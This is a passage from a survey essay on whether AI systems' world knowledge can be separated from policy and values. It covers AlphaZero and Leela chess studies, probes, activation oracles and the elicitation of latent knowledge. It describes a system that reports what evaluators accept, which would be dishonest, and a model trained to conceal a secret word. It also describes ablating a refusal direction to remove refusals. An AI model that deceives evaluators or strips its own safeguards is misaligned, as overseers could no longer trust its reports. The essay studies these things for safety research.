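Neither filter is conclusive. Students trained on a concept's examples improved more, even on random positions, than students trained on random positions. The examples were evidently good training material, but the students may have learned broader skills as well as the concept. The novelty test probably favours AlphaZero's patterns, because the vectors came from its games. It also measures what is unusual about the positions in human games, which is only indirect evidence of what people know.

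### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. They first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

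| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, which is impressive given how strong they already were. Results for individual concepts were more mixed, with improvement on eight, no change on three and a decline on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the spread of results across the 13 concepts implies a standard error of at least about 0.3. The improvement is probably real, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

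The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. A comparison group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions to test for this, though few world champions are available to take part.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were trying to learn. A grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. The sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6, but losing if it isn't.

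This example contains both the knowledge that the pawn's position decides whether the sacrifice works and the advice to play the bishop to g5 first. The extracted vector is closer to advice, because its only labels come from which lines the search rated higher. A vector that only tracked White's winning chances could satisfy the same inequalities. The rest of the procedure also concerns choices, since the student network copies move probabilities and the grandmasters' score counts matching moves.

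Successful teaching therefore doesn't show whether the grandmasters understood why the plans worked or only learned which sorts of moves AlphaZero tends to choose. Their comments suggest some understanding. One grandmaster explained that a quiet queen move stopped a knight from advancing, protected a square and prepared a pawn advance. A stronger test would change one detail of each new puzzle so that the plan failed. A player who understood the plan should abandon it, while one who had only picked up AlphaZero's style might still play it.

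Kim and colleagues suggest that a version of AlphaZero built on a language model could teach through conversation, introducing a new concept, choosing puzzles just beyond the player's current ability and answering questions about them. This could help players learn the reasons for a move, provided the explanations matched what the network had computed.

### Looking ahead in Leela

AlphaZero's network can also contain information about future moves. When McGrath and colleagues examined their probe for Stockfish's total score, they found 12 extreme errors in which the probe rated White's position too highly. White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search handles them, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes some of them into account.

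Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found much stronger evidence of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. They studied its policy network without the search. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine the activations for the square where a future move would land. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In each puzzle, the player makes the first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third.

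To find which squares mattered, the researchers changed a detail of the position, for example by removing a piece, and ran the network again. They then copied the activations for one square from this run into the original run. Doing this at layer 10 for the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55.

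Researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Removing this single connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker signs that Leela looks ahead to the fifth and seventh moves. Cruz also studied puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting Leela's information about the follow-up to one move often made the other more likely, so Leela seems to compare different lines. These effects varied greatly in strength with the type of position, and Cruz could not determine whether Leela was planning or using sophisticated pattern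 matching.

In either case, Leela represents the third move because it is part of a good plan, much as the Sokoban agent represents where it plans to push a box. A transition function instead predicts the position that follows a given move. The rules of chess determine that position, but not which move the opponent will choose or how the player will follow up. Jenner and colleagues and Cruz looked for moves in strong lines of play, so their experiments do not show whether Leela can also predict what follows a bad move.

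Some of Leela's components reflect the rules for how pieces move. Attention heads move information between squares, and Jenner and colleagues identified 78 whose patterns follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. Leela seems to use these heads to work out what a piece could do after a future move. However, the network did not have to learn these patterns from scratch. Its input encodes which squares a piece could reach from each square, and the program removes illegal moves from its output.

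### Facts and judgements in separate features

Facts about the board and judgements of value are partly separate inside Leela. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated each layer of a newer Leela network with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then interpreted some of the features and checked these interpretations against many positions.

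One feature in the first layer is active only on the opponent's knights. A feature in a middle layer is active only on squares that the player's knight can reach. In the last layer, some features indicate that the network's predicted value is very high or very low, and another nearly always marks the destination of the network's top-ranked move. A researcher could keep the knight features and discard the value features.

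Many of the most interesting features are harder to classify. One marks squares where the player's queen or rook could deliver checkmate. The rules alone determine which squares these are, but representing them is useful only because checkmate wins the game. The researchers also selected features they could interpret, so the examples do not show how much of the network can be divided this clearly.

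Leela's two outputs can also disagree. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) passed each layer's activations through the policy head to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead experiments gave similar results on these puzzles and on the ones Leela solved. In 97% of the 8,648, the value head gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose.

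The correct move was often a sacrifice, but Leela's late layers tend to favour safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The training objective does not explain the mistakes, because the search that generates Leela's training targets would have strongly favoured the correct moves.

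Leela had therefore computed the answers to these puzzles, but its policy output did not show them. A researcher could recover many of the answers by ignoring the policy's final choice, using an ordinary program to list the legal moves, and comparing the resulting positions with the value head. If the value head were removed too, there would be no simple way to tell which move was right.

### What would be left without policy and value

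If a researcher could remove everything from AlphaZero that depends on choosing moves or on winning, the network might still represent where the pieces are, which squares they can reach and which pawns are pinned. A short program can calculate all of this from the position. The network would lose the idea of provoking a pawn to h6 to prepare a queen sacrifice, because that idea is about how to win.

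Such ideas are still factual claims. "If both sides play well, White keeps an advantage after this move" is true or false whatever anyone wants, so a person can use AlphaZero's knowledge without sharing its goal. A player hoping for a Black victory can use the same evaluation with the sign reversed. But the statement still refers to good play and to winning, so we can't remove these and keep the claim. We can state which goal and which players the evaluation assumes.

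Evaluative knowledge is also less reusable than a transition function. The rules of chess help in planning for any goal, such as making the game last as long as possible. AlphaZero's evaluation would help much less with that goal, because it was trained to predict which positions lead to wins, not which lead to long games.

Chess is an extreme case because people already know the rules completely, and nearly all the difficulty is in working out what to do. With a robot arm or an unfamiliar game, learning how the environment works is a large part of the problem, so a model of the environment could be very useful even without a policy or values. Such a model leaves out more when it is harder to get from the rules to good decisions.

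## World knowledge and trained behaviour in language models

AlphaZero's network has separate outputs for moves and for the expected result, so a researcher can compare what it would play with how it rates the position. A language model has only one output, a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In the first stage of training, which uses existing text, these probabilities are predictions of what someone wrote. When people use the model, a program chooses a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probabilities then serve as a policy, where the state is the text so far and each action adds one token.

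A language model's predictions don't directly express what it has learned about the world, because they also reflect the mistakes people make in writing. Suppose a quarter of the sentences that name Australia's capital wrongly name Sydney. The best prediction gives Sydney a probability of 0.25, or more if the text already contains other mistakes. A model could predict this and still represent the capital as Canberra, which would help it predict what careful writers say. Post-training then changes the output by rewarding replies that follow instructions or complete tasks. The finished model's answers therefore depend on what it has learned about the world, what people tend to write, and what developers rewarded.

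### Weight changes from predicting and from acting

One way to separate knowledge from behaviour is to train for each in turn and compare the changes in the weights. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* does this with a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation in which an agent has to find and use objects. World-model training rewarded the model when its prediction of the next observation was close enough in meaning to the actual observation. Policy training rewarded it for completing tasks.

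On in-distribution tasks, which resemble the training tasks, the original model succeeded 19.8% of the time. World-model training alone raised this to 33.6%, policy training alone to 84.6%, and world-model training followed by policy training to 87.0%. Adding world-model training before policy training helped more on out-of-distribution tasks, where it raised the success rate from 71.9% to 81.8%. The form of the prediction task also mattered, since training the model to reproduce the next observation word for word lowered its success rate to 5.0%.

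Each stage of training leaves a weight difference, the weights after the stage minus the weights before it. For a single weight matrix, the difference Δ is also a matrix, and we can write it as a sum of simple terms:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern v in the layer's input and adds one pattern u to the layer's output, with strength σ. The v's are the update's input directions and the u's are its output directions. Both are called singular vectors, and the leading ones are those with the largest σ.

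Projection keeps only the part of an update that lies along chosen directions. Suppose the world-model update points east and the policy update goes 3 units east and 4 north. Projecting the policy update onto the world-model direction leaves 3 units east, and removing that direction leaves 4 units north. The researchers did the same with the 500 leading directions of the world-model update in each matrix. They changed only the policy update that followed world-model training, and then tested the model again.

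| Part of the policy update that remained | In-distribution success | Out-of-distribution success |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 87.0% | 81.8% |
| All except the world-model update's output directions | 91.7% | 84.9% |
| Only those output directions | 60.4% | 56.8% |
| Only 500 random output directions | 50.3% | 49.5% |
| All except the world-model update's input directions | 89.6% | 77.6% |
| Only those input directions | 83.6% | 79.7% |
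| Only 500 random input directions | 42.7% | 39.6% |
| None of it | 33.6% | 31.8% |

The two updates evidently respond to many of the same input features, since keeping only the shared inputs preserves nearly all the benefit of policy training, while keeping 500 random inputs preserves little. But the updates mostly write to different output directions. For example, both might respond to a closed drawer, with one helping to predict what the agent will see after opening it and the other making the action "open the drawer" more likely.

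Nearly orthogonal outputs are weaker evidence of separation than they seem. Most of these matrices have thousands of output directions, so removing any 500 might do little harm. The random controls don't test this, because they only keep directions and never remove them. Two unrelated directions in such a large space are also nearly orthogonal by default. The paper also measures the overlap between the leading directions of two policy updates, one trained from the original model and one trained after world-model training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap is 0.04 for outputs and 0.63 for inputs. Two updates for the same tasks can therefore have nearly orthogonal outputs, so orthogonality doesn't distinguish knowledge from behaviour.

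Tests of the models' predictions give more direct evidence that world knowledge and trained behaviour can coexist. Policy training alone made the model worse at predicting the next observation, but a model that had first received world-model training kept most of its improvement after policy training. Merging a world-model-trained model with a separately trained policy, without further training, raised average success from 78.3% for the policy alone to 83.2%, close to the 84.4% for training in sequence.

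Shared inputs make it harder to remove one update without damaging the other. Removing the world-model update's input directions from the policy trained from the original model reduced in-distribution success from 84.6% to 65.9%. The policy trained after the world model was much less sensitive to this removal, apparently because it had also learned to use other inputs. The same geometry appeared on a second benchmark, in which the agent uses tools while talking to a simulated user, but the shared inputs preserved less of the benefit.

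Weight differences have a more basic limitation as a way to isolate a model's knowledge. They require copies of the model from before and after each training stage, and they contain only what that stage changed. The original model had presumably learned a lot about kitchens and drawers from ordinary text, and these experiments do not separate that knowledge from the rest of the model.

### Where facts are stored

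Researchers have also used other methods to locate facts that models learn from ordinary text. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing. As in the Leela experiments, it copies activations from one run to another to find which ones restore a correct answer. They also introduced ROME, which changes a fact by editing the weights of one layer. An edit could change the answer to a question about a subject but did not change the answer to the reverse question. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers where causal tracing located a fact were not reliably the best layers to edit. Tracing can show where information matters as the model processes a sentence, but the weights may store that information elsewhere.

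Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used a version of causal tracing to test whether post-training changes where a model stores facts. They gave models pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether each was true. They then ran the false statement again, replaced one activation with the corresponding one from the true statement, and measured how far the answer moved towards "true". They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the information affected the answer.

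For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps before and after full post-training were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. Activations from the original model nearly always worked when copied into the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training does not change where the model stores knowledge, but adapts the old representations and adds new ones.

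The maps are too coarse to determine where the facts are stored. They average over many statements, and the researchers set all values in the lower half of the range to zero. The remaining high values are mostly at the subject, the object and the last token, where almost any model would need to process the sentence. Two models could therefore have very similar maps but store a particular fact in different weights. Activations from the original model still work after post-training, which is better evidence of continuity.

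The study also compares two directions in activation space, one related to truth and one to refusing requests. The truth direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. A probe built from the original model's truth direction classified statements in the post-trained model about as accurately as one built from the post-trained model, with differences of less than four percentage points on six test sets.

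Removing the post-trained model's own refusal direction reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the original model's direction reduced them only to 95%. Post-training seems to have changed refusal much more than the model's representation of simple facts. A truth probe developed before post-training may therefore still work afterwards, at least for statements as simple as these.

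### Rare facts and general computation

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's weights by how widely the model uses them. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction. If a model has memorised a passage, a small change in certain directions can damage its recall, so the curvature for that passage is high in those directions. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 50 for one passage in a thousand and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every passage. Their averages are 0.05 and 1, so the direction that matters only to the memorised passage is almost flat on average.

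To estimate these averages, the researchers recorded the activations entering each weight matrix and the gradients at its output, which show how changes in the output would affect the loss. They found the main patterns in both and rewrote the matrix as a sum of components, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern. A component's curvature is approximately λμ, where μ measures the strength of its input pattern and λ the strength of its output pattern. The researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They edited matrices in three layers of OLMo-2, another model with 7 billion parameters.

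| What the task requires | Share of original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit barely affected the model's ability to use a supplied fact but reduced its ability to recall one. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts declined most. Accuracy on naming a country's largest city changed very little, while accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%.

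The method therefore separates widely used computation from narrowly used computation, which is not the same as separating knowledge from behaviour. The edit keeps common facts along with the widely used computation and deletes rare facts along with memorised text. Arithmetic, which most people would call a skill, behaves more like a rare fact. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Researchers can't isolate the knowledge by keeping only the deleted part, because a model presumably needs the widely used computation to interpret a question and turn the stored fact into an answer.

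### Answers a model can rank but not produce

If the knowledge can't be lifted out of the weights, researchers can still test how much of it fails to reach the output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, start from a definition of knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Take every pair of a correct answer and a plausible incorrect answer to a question. For any way of scoring answers,

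K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score may use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that the model would generate them put only three pairs in the right order. Ranking them by the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether each answer was true got five pairs right, and a linear probe on the model's activations got all eight.

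The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was not among them. Another language model judged which answers were correct. The researchers trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

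The probe gave a higher K than any of the external scores for all three models and all four types of question. K was 40% higher on average, from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. When the model also had to give the correct answer a probability below 1%, the share fell to 7.2%.

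The probe had one advantage in this comparison, which was that it was trained on about 2,000 questions while the external scores had no training questions. The definition also requires comparison with every possible external score, and the study tried only three. A better prompt, or a model trained to judge its own answers, might close some of the gap. The probe's training examples treated the model's first-choice answers as correct and less likely samples as incorrect, so the probe could have simply learned to prefer likely answers. But it would then have ranked answers that the model never produced near the bottom. Its success on questions where the model never produced the right answer is therefore fairly strong evidence that the activations contain information about which answer is right.

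Later work suggests that much of this knowledge is accessible with the right cue. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token made every model less accurate. In tests on one model, a plausible but wrong token also reduced accuracy, while a generic opening phrase had no effect.

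A first token also contains information that might make the rest of the answer easy to guess, so Sok and colleagues compared correct openings with incorrect ones of the same type that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued the correct openings more confidently, but rarely produced them unaided because they rated other, wrong openings as more likely. The error is in the choice of the first token, which then constrains the rest of the answer, so the policy fails as well as memory.

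*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in larger models without looking inside them. The study took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the part of the article before it, and as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first reasoning in writing. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

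The two criteria exaggerate the gap somewhat. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly, so inconsistent answers alone would produce a gap. The results for reversed questions are harder to explain this way. Models did worse on them than on direct questions, except when the answer appeared among several choices. These failures may therefore be due partly to a limit on what models can retrieve, although they had looked like a limit on what models store.

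### Searching for beliefs without labels

The probe in *Inside-Out* learned from questions with known answers. Researchers would also like to discover what a model believes about questions that nobody can answer, for which there are no labels. A method called contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks instead for a direction in the activations that behaves like a belief. For each question, the researcher runs the model on two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe assigns the first text a probability p⁺ and the second a probability p⁻. It then learns to reduce

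[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rewards confidence, since otherwise the probe could give 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that properties unrelated to belief can also satisfy these conditions. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has the property, and swap the two values when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. Whether training finds truth or some other property depends on which is easiest for the probe to find in the activations.

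The researchers tested this with film reviews, which models had to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised probes' accuracy on the reviews then fell to chance (50%), and many separated the two words perfectly. The activations still contained the difference between positive and negative reviews, but the random words were more prominent.

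A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general views without stating her opinion on each example, and nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes still learned what she would think. This is a serious problem in a text predictor, which has to represent what many different people believe. Those beliefs also obey the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Farquhar and colleagues got similar results from simpler methods that don't use this rule, so improving the loss may not be enough.

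In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, including probes and prompts that need no labels, and probes trained on easy questions in the hope that they would work on hard ones. They used the methods to judge the factual accuracy of politicians' statements, but nearly every method's predictions matched political leaning better than accuracy. Most methods also lost over ten percentage points of accuracy on mathematics problems when the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of the solutions.

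Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. The methods were about as confident on the judgements as on the mathematics. Combining several probes, or combining unlabelled data with easy labelled questions, helped in some tests but not reliably. Most worryingly, these failures would be hard to notice in practice. Researchers could recognise them here because they had the correct labels, but the methods are most useful where no labels exist.

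The alternative is to train the model to report its beliefs, by rewarding correct answers to questions that people can check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that such training can't guarantee honesty, even if every judgement during training is correct. Suppose developers train a system to answer questions about weather reports. The training could produce a system that gives its own best estimate, or one that gives the answer the evaluators would accept. As long as the evaluators are right, the two systems give the same answers and receive the same rewards. If a broken gauge later convinces the evaluators that a windy day is calm, the first system reports wind and the second does not.

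A training method that depends only on behaviour treats these systems identically, so it may produce either. The theorem doesn't show how often it would produce the dishonest one, and ordinary training may favour one system because it is simpler to learn. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine activations. But as the unsupervised probes show, researchers using these methods still have to distinguish the model's beliefs from its representation of what people, including the evaluators, believe.

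### Asking a second model

Activation oracles, which Anthropic described in 2025, are language models that answer questions about the activations of another model, the target. The oracle usually starts as a copy of the target. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, and a program adds the target's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholder positions. Researchers train the oracle to answer questions about how the target will behave under given instructions, to classify the text that the target was processing, and to predict the text before or after the point where they took the activations.

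In one test, researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. They then gave the oracle the model's activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn and asked for the word. In three of four such tests, which all aimed to uncover something that training had added to a model, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method.

These are good tests because the oracle was trained only on the original model, before further training added the secret. If the prompt contains no clues, a correct answer must come from the activations. An oracle is also much more convenient than a set of probes, since a researcher can ask a new question without training anything.

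It is harder to tell where the answer to an ordinary question comes from. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several details about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might draw that conclusion itself and report it as something the target model had represented. A powerful probe can also compute an answer itself, but an oracle has a language model's general knowledge as well and can make plausible guesses. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related confound, in which the oracle reconstructs the text that the target was reading and answers from the text alone. The paper proposes better conversational training data and the use of activations from several layers and positions as partial solutions to these problems.

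The oracle is also a trained language model, with its own habits of answering. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracles answer in plain sentences with no sign of certainty, and that they often answer even when their confidence is low. Asking an oracle to state its confidence may not help much. The paper cites earlier work in which a linear probe on a language model's activations could predict whether its answer was correct, while the model's written confidence was almost uninformative.

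Oracles can also miss information that an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words, and reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a belief is therefore weak evidence that the target model lacks it.

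Researchers can test for some of these errors. They can give a language model the target's text without the activations. If it answers as well as the oracle, the oracle's answer may not depend on the target's internal state. They can also plant known facts in a target model, as in the secret-word test, and count how often the oracle misses them or reports facts that nobody planted. For facts they did not plant and can't check, researchers would still need to intervene on the target's activations.

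## Whether world knowledge forms a separate module, and how to train for one

Probes, oracles and weight differences are all methods for finding knowledge among everything else a network has learned. They would be much easier to use if networks stored their world knowledge in one place. Some researchers expect sufficiently capable systems to develop such a module without anyone designing it, while others want to build in the separation from the start.

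### The argument for a natural module

The independent researcher Thane Ruthenis argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that world knowledge would naturally form a separate module in an advanced agent. Such an agent would have many parts that use this knowledge, including a planner and a large collection of learned heuristics. Parts that work together need a stable format for the information they exchange. Since nearly every part needs the world model, its concepts should take a format that all the parts can use. Researchers could then decode that format once and read the whole model, instead of interpreting one concept at a time. Ruthenis doesn't expect the heuristics themselves to follow any such format internally.

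Knowledge in a common format could still be scattered across the network. Ruthenis thinks that agents will have to pool it because actions have distant consequences. Suppose an AI plays chess and debates with people. It can keep a separate model for each activity if the two never affect each other. But if it debates its opponent during the game, the argument may distract the opponent, and the opponent's moves may reveal how they think. The AI could start an argument to win the game. A planner can't know in advance which facts will matter for a goal, so it needs access to all of them.

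The proposal is to discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on it. Letcher and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they used models extracted by P-learning to plan for new tasks, with reward functions they wrote themselves. Ruthenis would instead define the new goal using concepts found in the world model, such as what a person means by an instruction. Because the new policy would be trained from scratch, it would not inherit the old agent's goals.

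Ruthenis acknowledges that current networks don't seem to work this way. When researchers edit a fact in a language model, for example, related facts often don't change to match. Ruthenis suggests that either our tools have missed the unified model, or networks may develop one only when they are more capable. Either could be true, but together these explanations make the claim hard to test, because any failure to find a module can be attributed to inadequate tools or an insufficiently capable network.

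The argument about formats is also weaker than it looks. MuZero's prediction function learned to read both encoded and predicted states, although they lay in different regions of the latent space, so using one function for both doesn't guarantee a common format. Even a common format need not produce a separate module. In a transformer, every layer reads from and adds to the same set of activations, which carries both knowledge and the information that determines the next token.

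### Natural abstractions

Even a separate world model would be hard to read if its concepts were very different from ours. Ruthenis relies here on John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the useful ways of summarising the world depend largely on the world itself, so different learners should arrive at many of the same concepts.

Ruthenis's *Research Agenda*, from September 2025, describes an abstraction as the information that the low-level parts of a system share. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 1,000 times. Any few hundred tosses are enough to estimate the coin's bias. Once we know the bias, however, one toss tells us nothing more about another. If Λ is the bias and x_1 to x_n are the tosses, then

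P(x_1, …, x_n | Λ) = P(x_1 | Λ) × … × P(x_n | Λ).

A coin's bias is a natural summary of its tosses because it accounts for everything they have in common and we can recover it from many different subsets of them. A tree's species plays a similar role for its leaves. Anyone who wants to predict unseen leaves from seen ones has a reason to learn the species, whatever they want the prediction for.

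Some evidence from trained networks fits this hypothesis. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, yet its evaluations weighted the pieces in nearly the proportions that chess books give. Other results fit less well. A network that Vafa and colleagues trained to predict orbits showed no sign of having learned Newton's concept of force.

The hypothesis also doesn't imply that we could understand every concept the AI learns. One commenter on Ruthenis's post pointed out that we can expect to understand a concept only if it has a natural abstraction, the AI devotes enough capacity to learning it faithfully, and people can grasp it. The commenter thought that concepts of common things, such as trees and dogs, would probably meet these conditions.

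### What training leaves out

Several sets of abstractions can describe the same world. As Ruthenis notes, one learner might group people by country and another by profession, and nobody could recover the concept of a mathematician from the groups based on country. Another commenter used this point against the proposal, arguing that a world model might contain several rough matches for a human concept, give them different weights, and omit other ways of describing the world entirely. The omissions can depend on how developers train the AI. Finding good goals inside an arbitrary trained network is therefore not enough, and the search for them has to influence how the network learns.

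Ruthenis agreed that an AI would learn only the layers of abstraction it has a use for, but thought this might be a serious problem only for an especially muddled concept such as "human values". Ruthenis expected concepts such as moral philosophy, or an AI's willingness to accept correction, to be more definite, and thought the natural abstraction hypothesis would have failed if they were not.

With this reply, the hypothesis loses most of what matters for reading knowledge out of existing agents. Ruthenis's own argument that agents need world models rests on the Gooder Regulator Theorem. It says that an agent with a minimal memory must retain everything in its training data that affects its best action. A self-driving car would therefore learn about heavy clouds, because they bring rain, but could discard information about planes. Its world model might be accurate and easy to read but useless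 to an air traffic controller. The hypothesis is more plausible for systems trained on a very wide range of data or tasks, because they need to make more distinctions.

Ruthenis raises a further difficulty with the proposal to discard everything except the world model. The term "world model" covers both a store of concepts and an engine for simulating situations, and the engine may use the agent's heuristics. Someone who imagines walking through a dark forest may feel afraid and expect predators. That expectation is useful, but it may be stored only as a habit of reacting to darkness. If so, removing the heuristics would also remove some of the agent's ability to predict. Ruthenis calls this part of the post speculative, but MuZero shows a related dependence. Search with its learned model failed in two of three environments without guidance from the learned policy and values.

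### Values and a model of values

Steven Byrnes draws the boundary by function. He holds that the value function lies outside the world model, both mathematically and in the brain, where he places the world model in the cortex and the value function in the striatum. He was responding to the idea that one variable in the world model might carry a flag that marks it as the value function and connects it to decisions. It is unclear what would attach the flag to the right variable, or what would happen if no variable fitted.

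The world model may still learn a model of the value function. An adult's world model can represent their values just as it represents their arm, and in both cases the representation is separate from the thing itself. Byrnes thinks that the world models of simple fish and very young children probably don't represent their values. The other participant in the discussion partly agreed, reasoning that people sometimes knowingly act against their values, so whatever controls those decisions must differ from the values they believe they have.

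On this view, if a researcher found the concept "what I want" in an AI's world model, it would be the AI's description of itself, which could be wrong. That description might remain after the value function was discarded, but it would no longer control anything unless the new policy used it.

Byrnes cites AlphaZero as a system with this division, but people supplied the rules of the game, and the parts AlphaZero learned share most of their layers. So a difference in function is a reason to build two modules but does not guarantee that training will produce them.

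### LeCun's separate modules

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an architecture that separates world knowledge from action and values. Its main parts learn from different signals.

| Module | What it does | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts future states, including the results of possible actions | Observations of what happens next |
| Intrinsic cost | Measures how bad a state is for the agent | Nothing, because designers fix it in advance |
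| Critic | Predicts future intrinsic cost | Past states and the costs that followed them |
| Actor | Searches for actions with a low predicted cost | Its own search results, which a faster policy can learn to imitate |

The world model predicts a representation of the next observation instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. Developers also need a training objective that keeps the representations of different observations distinct. Without one, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* explains, an encoder could turn every observation into the same constant, making the representation useless even though prediction would be perfect.

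If this works, the reward never has to shape the world model directly. Some planners of this kind use the goal only when the agent acts, in the form of a target representation z_g. The agent chooses actions that minimise the expected distance between z_g and the state the model predicts, so changing the goal only requires changing z_g.

LeCun's design removes reward from the world model's loss, but goals can still influence what the model learns. Its configurator adjusts the other modules, including the world model, to the current task. LeCun also suggests training the representation to predict quantities known to matter for the task, which would make it more useful but less neutral. And once the agent starts to act, its policy determines what the world model observes. According to the blog post *What Should a Robot Dream About?*, LeCun has left Meta and raised a billion-dollar seed round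 to build world models.

### Scientist AI

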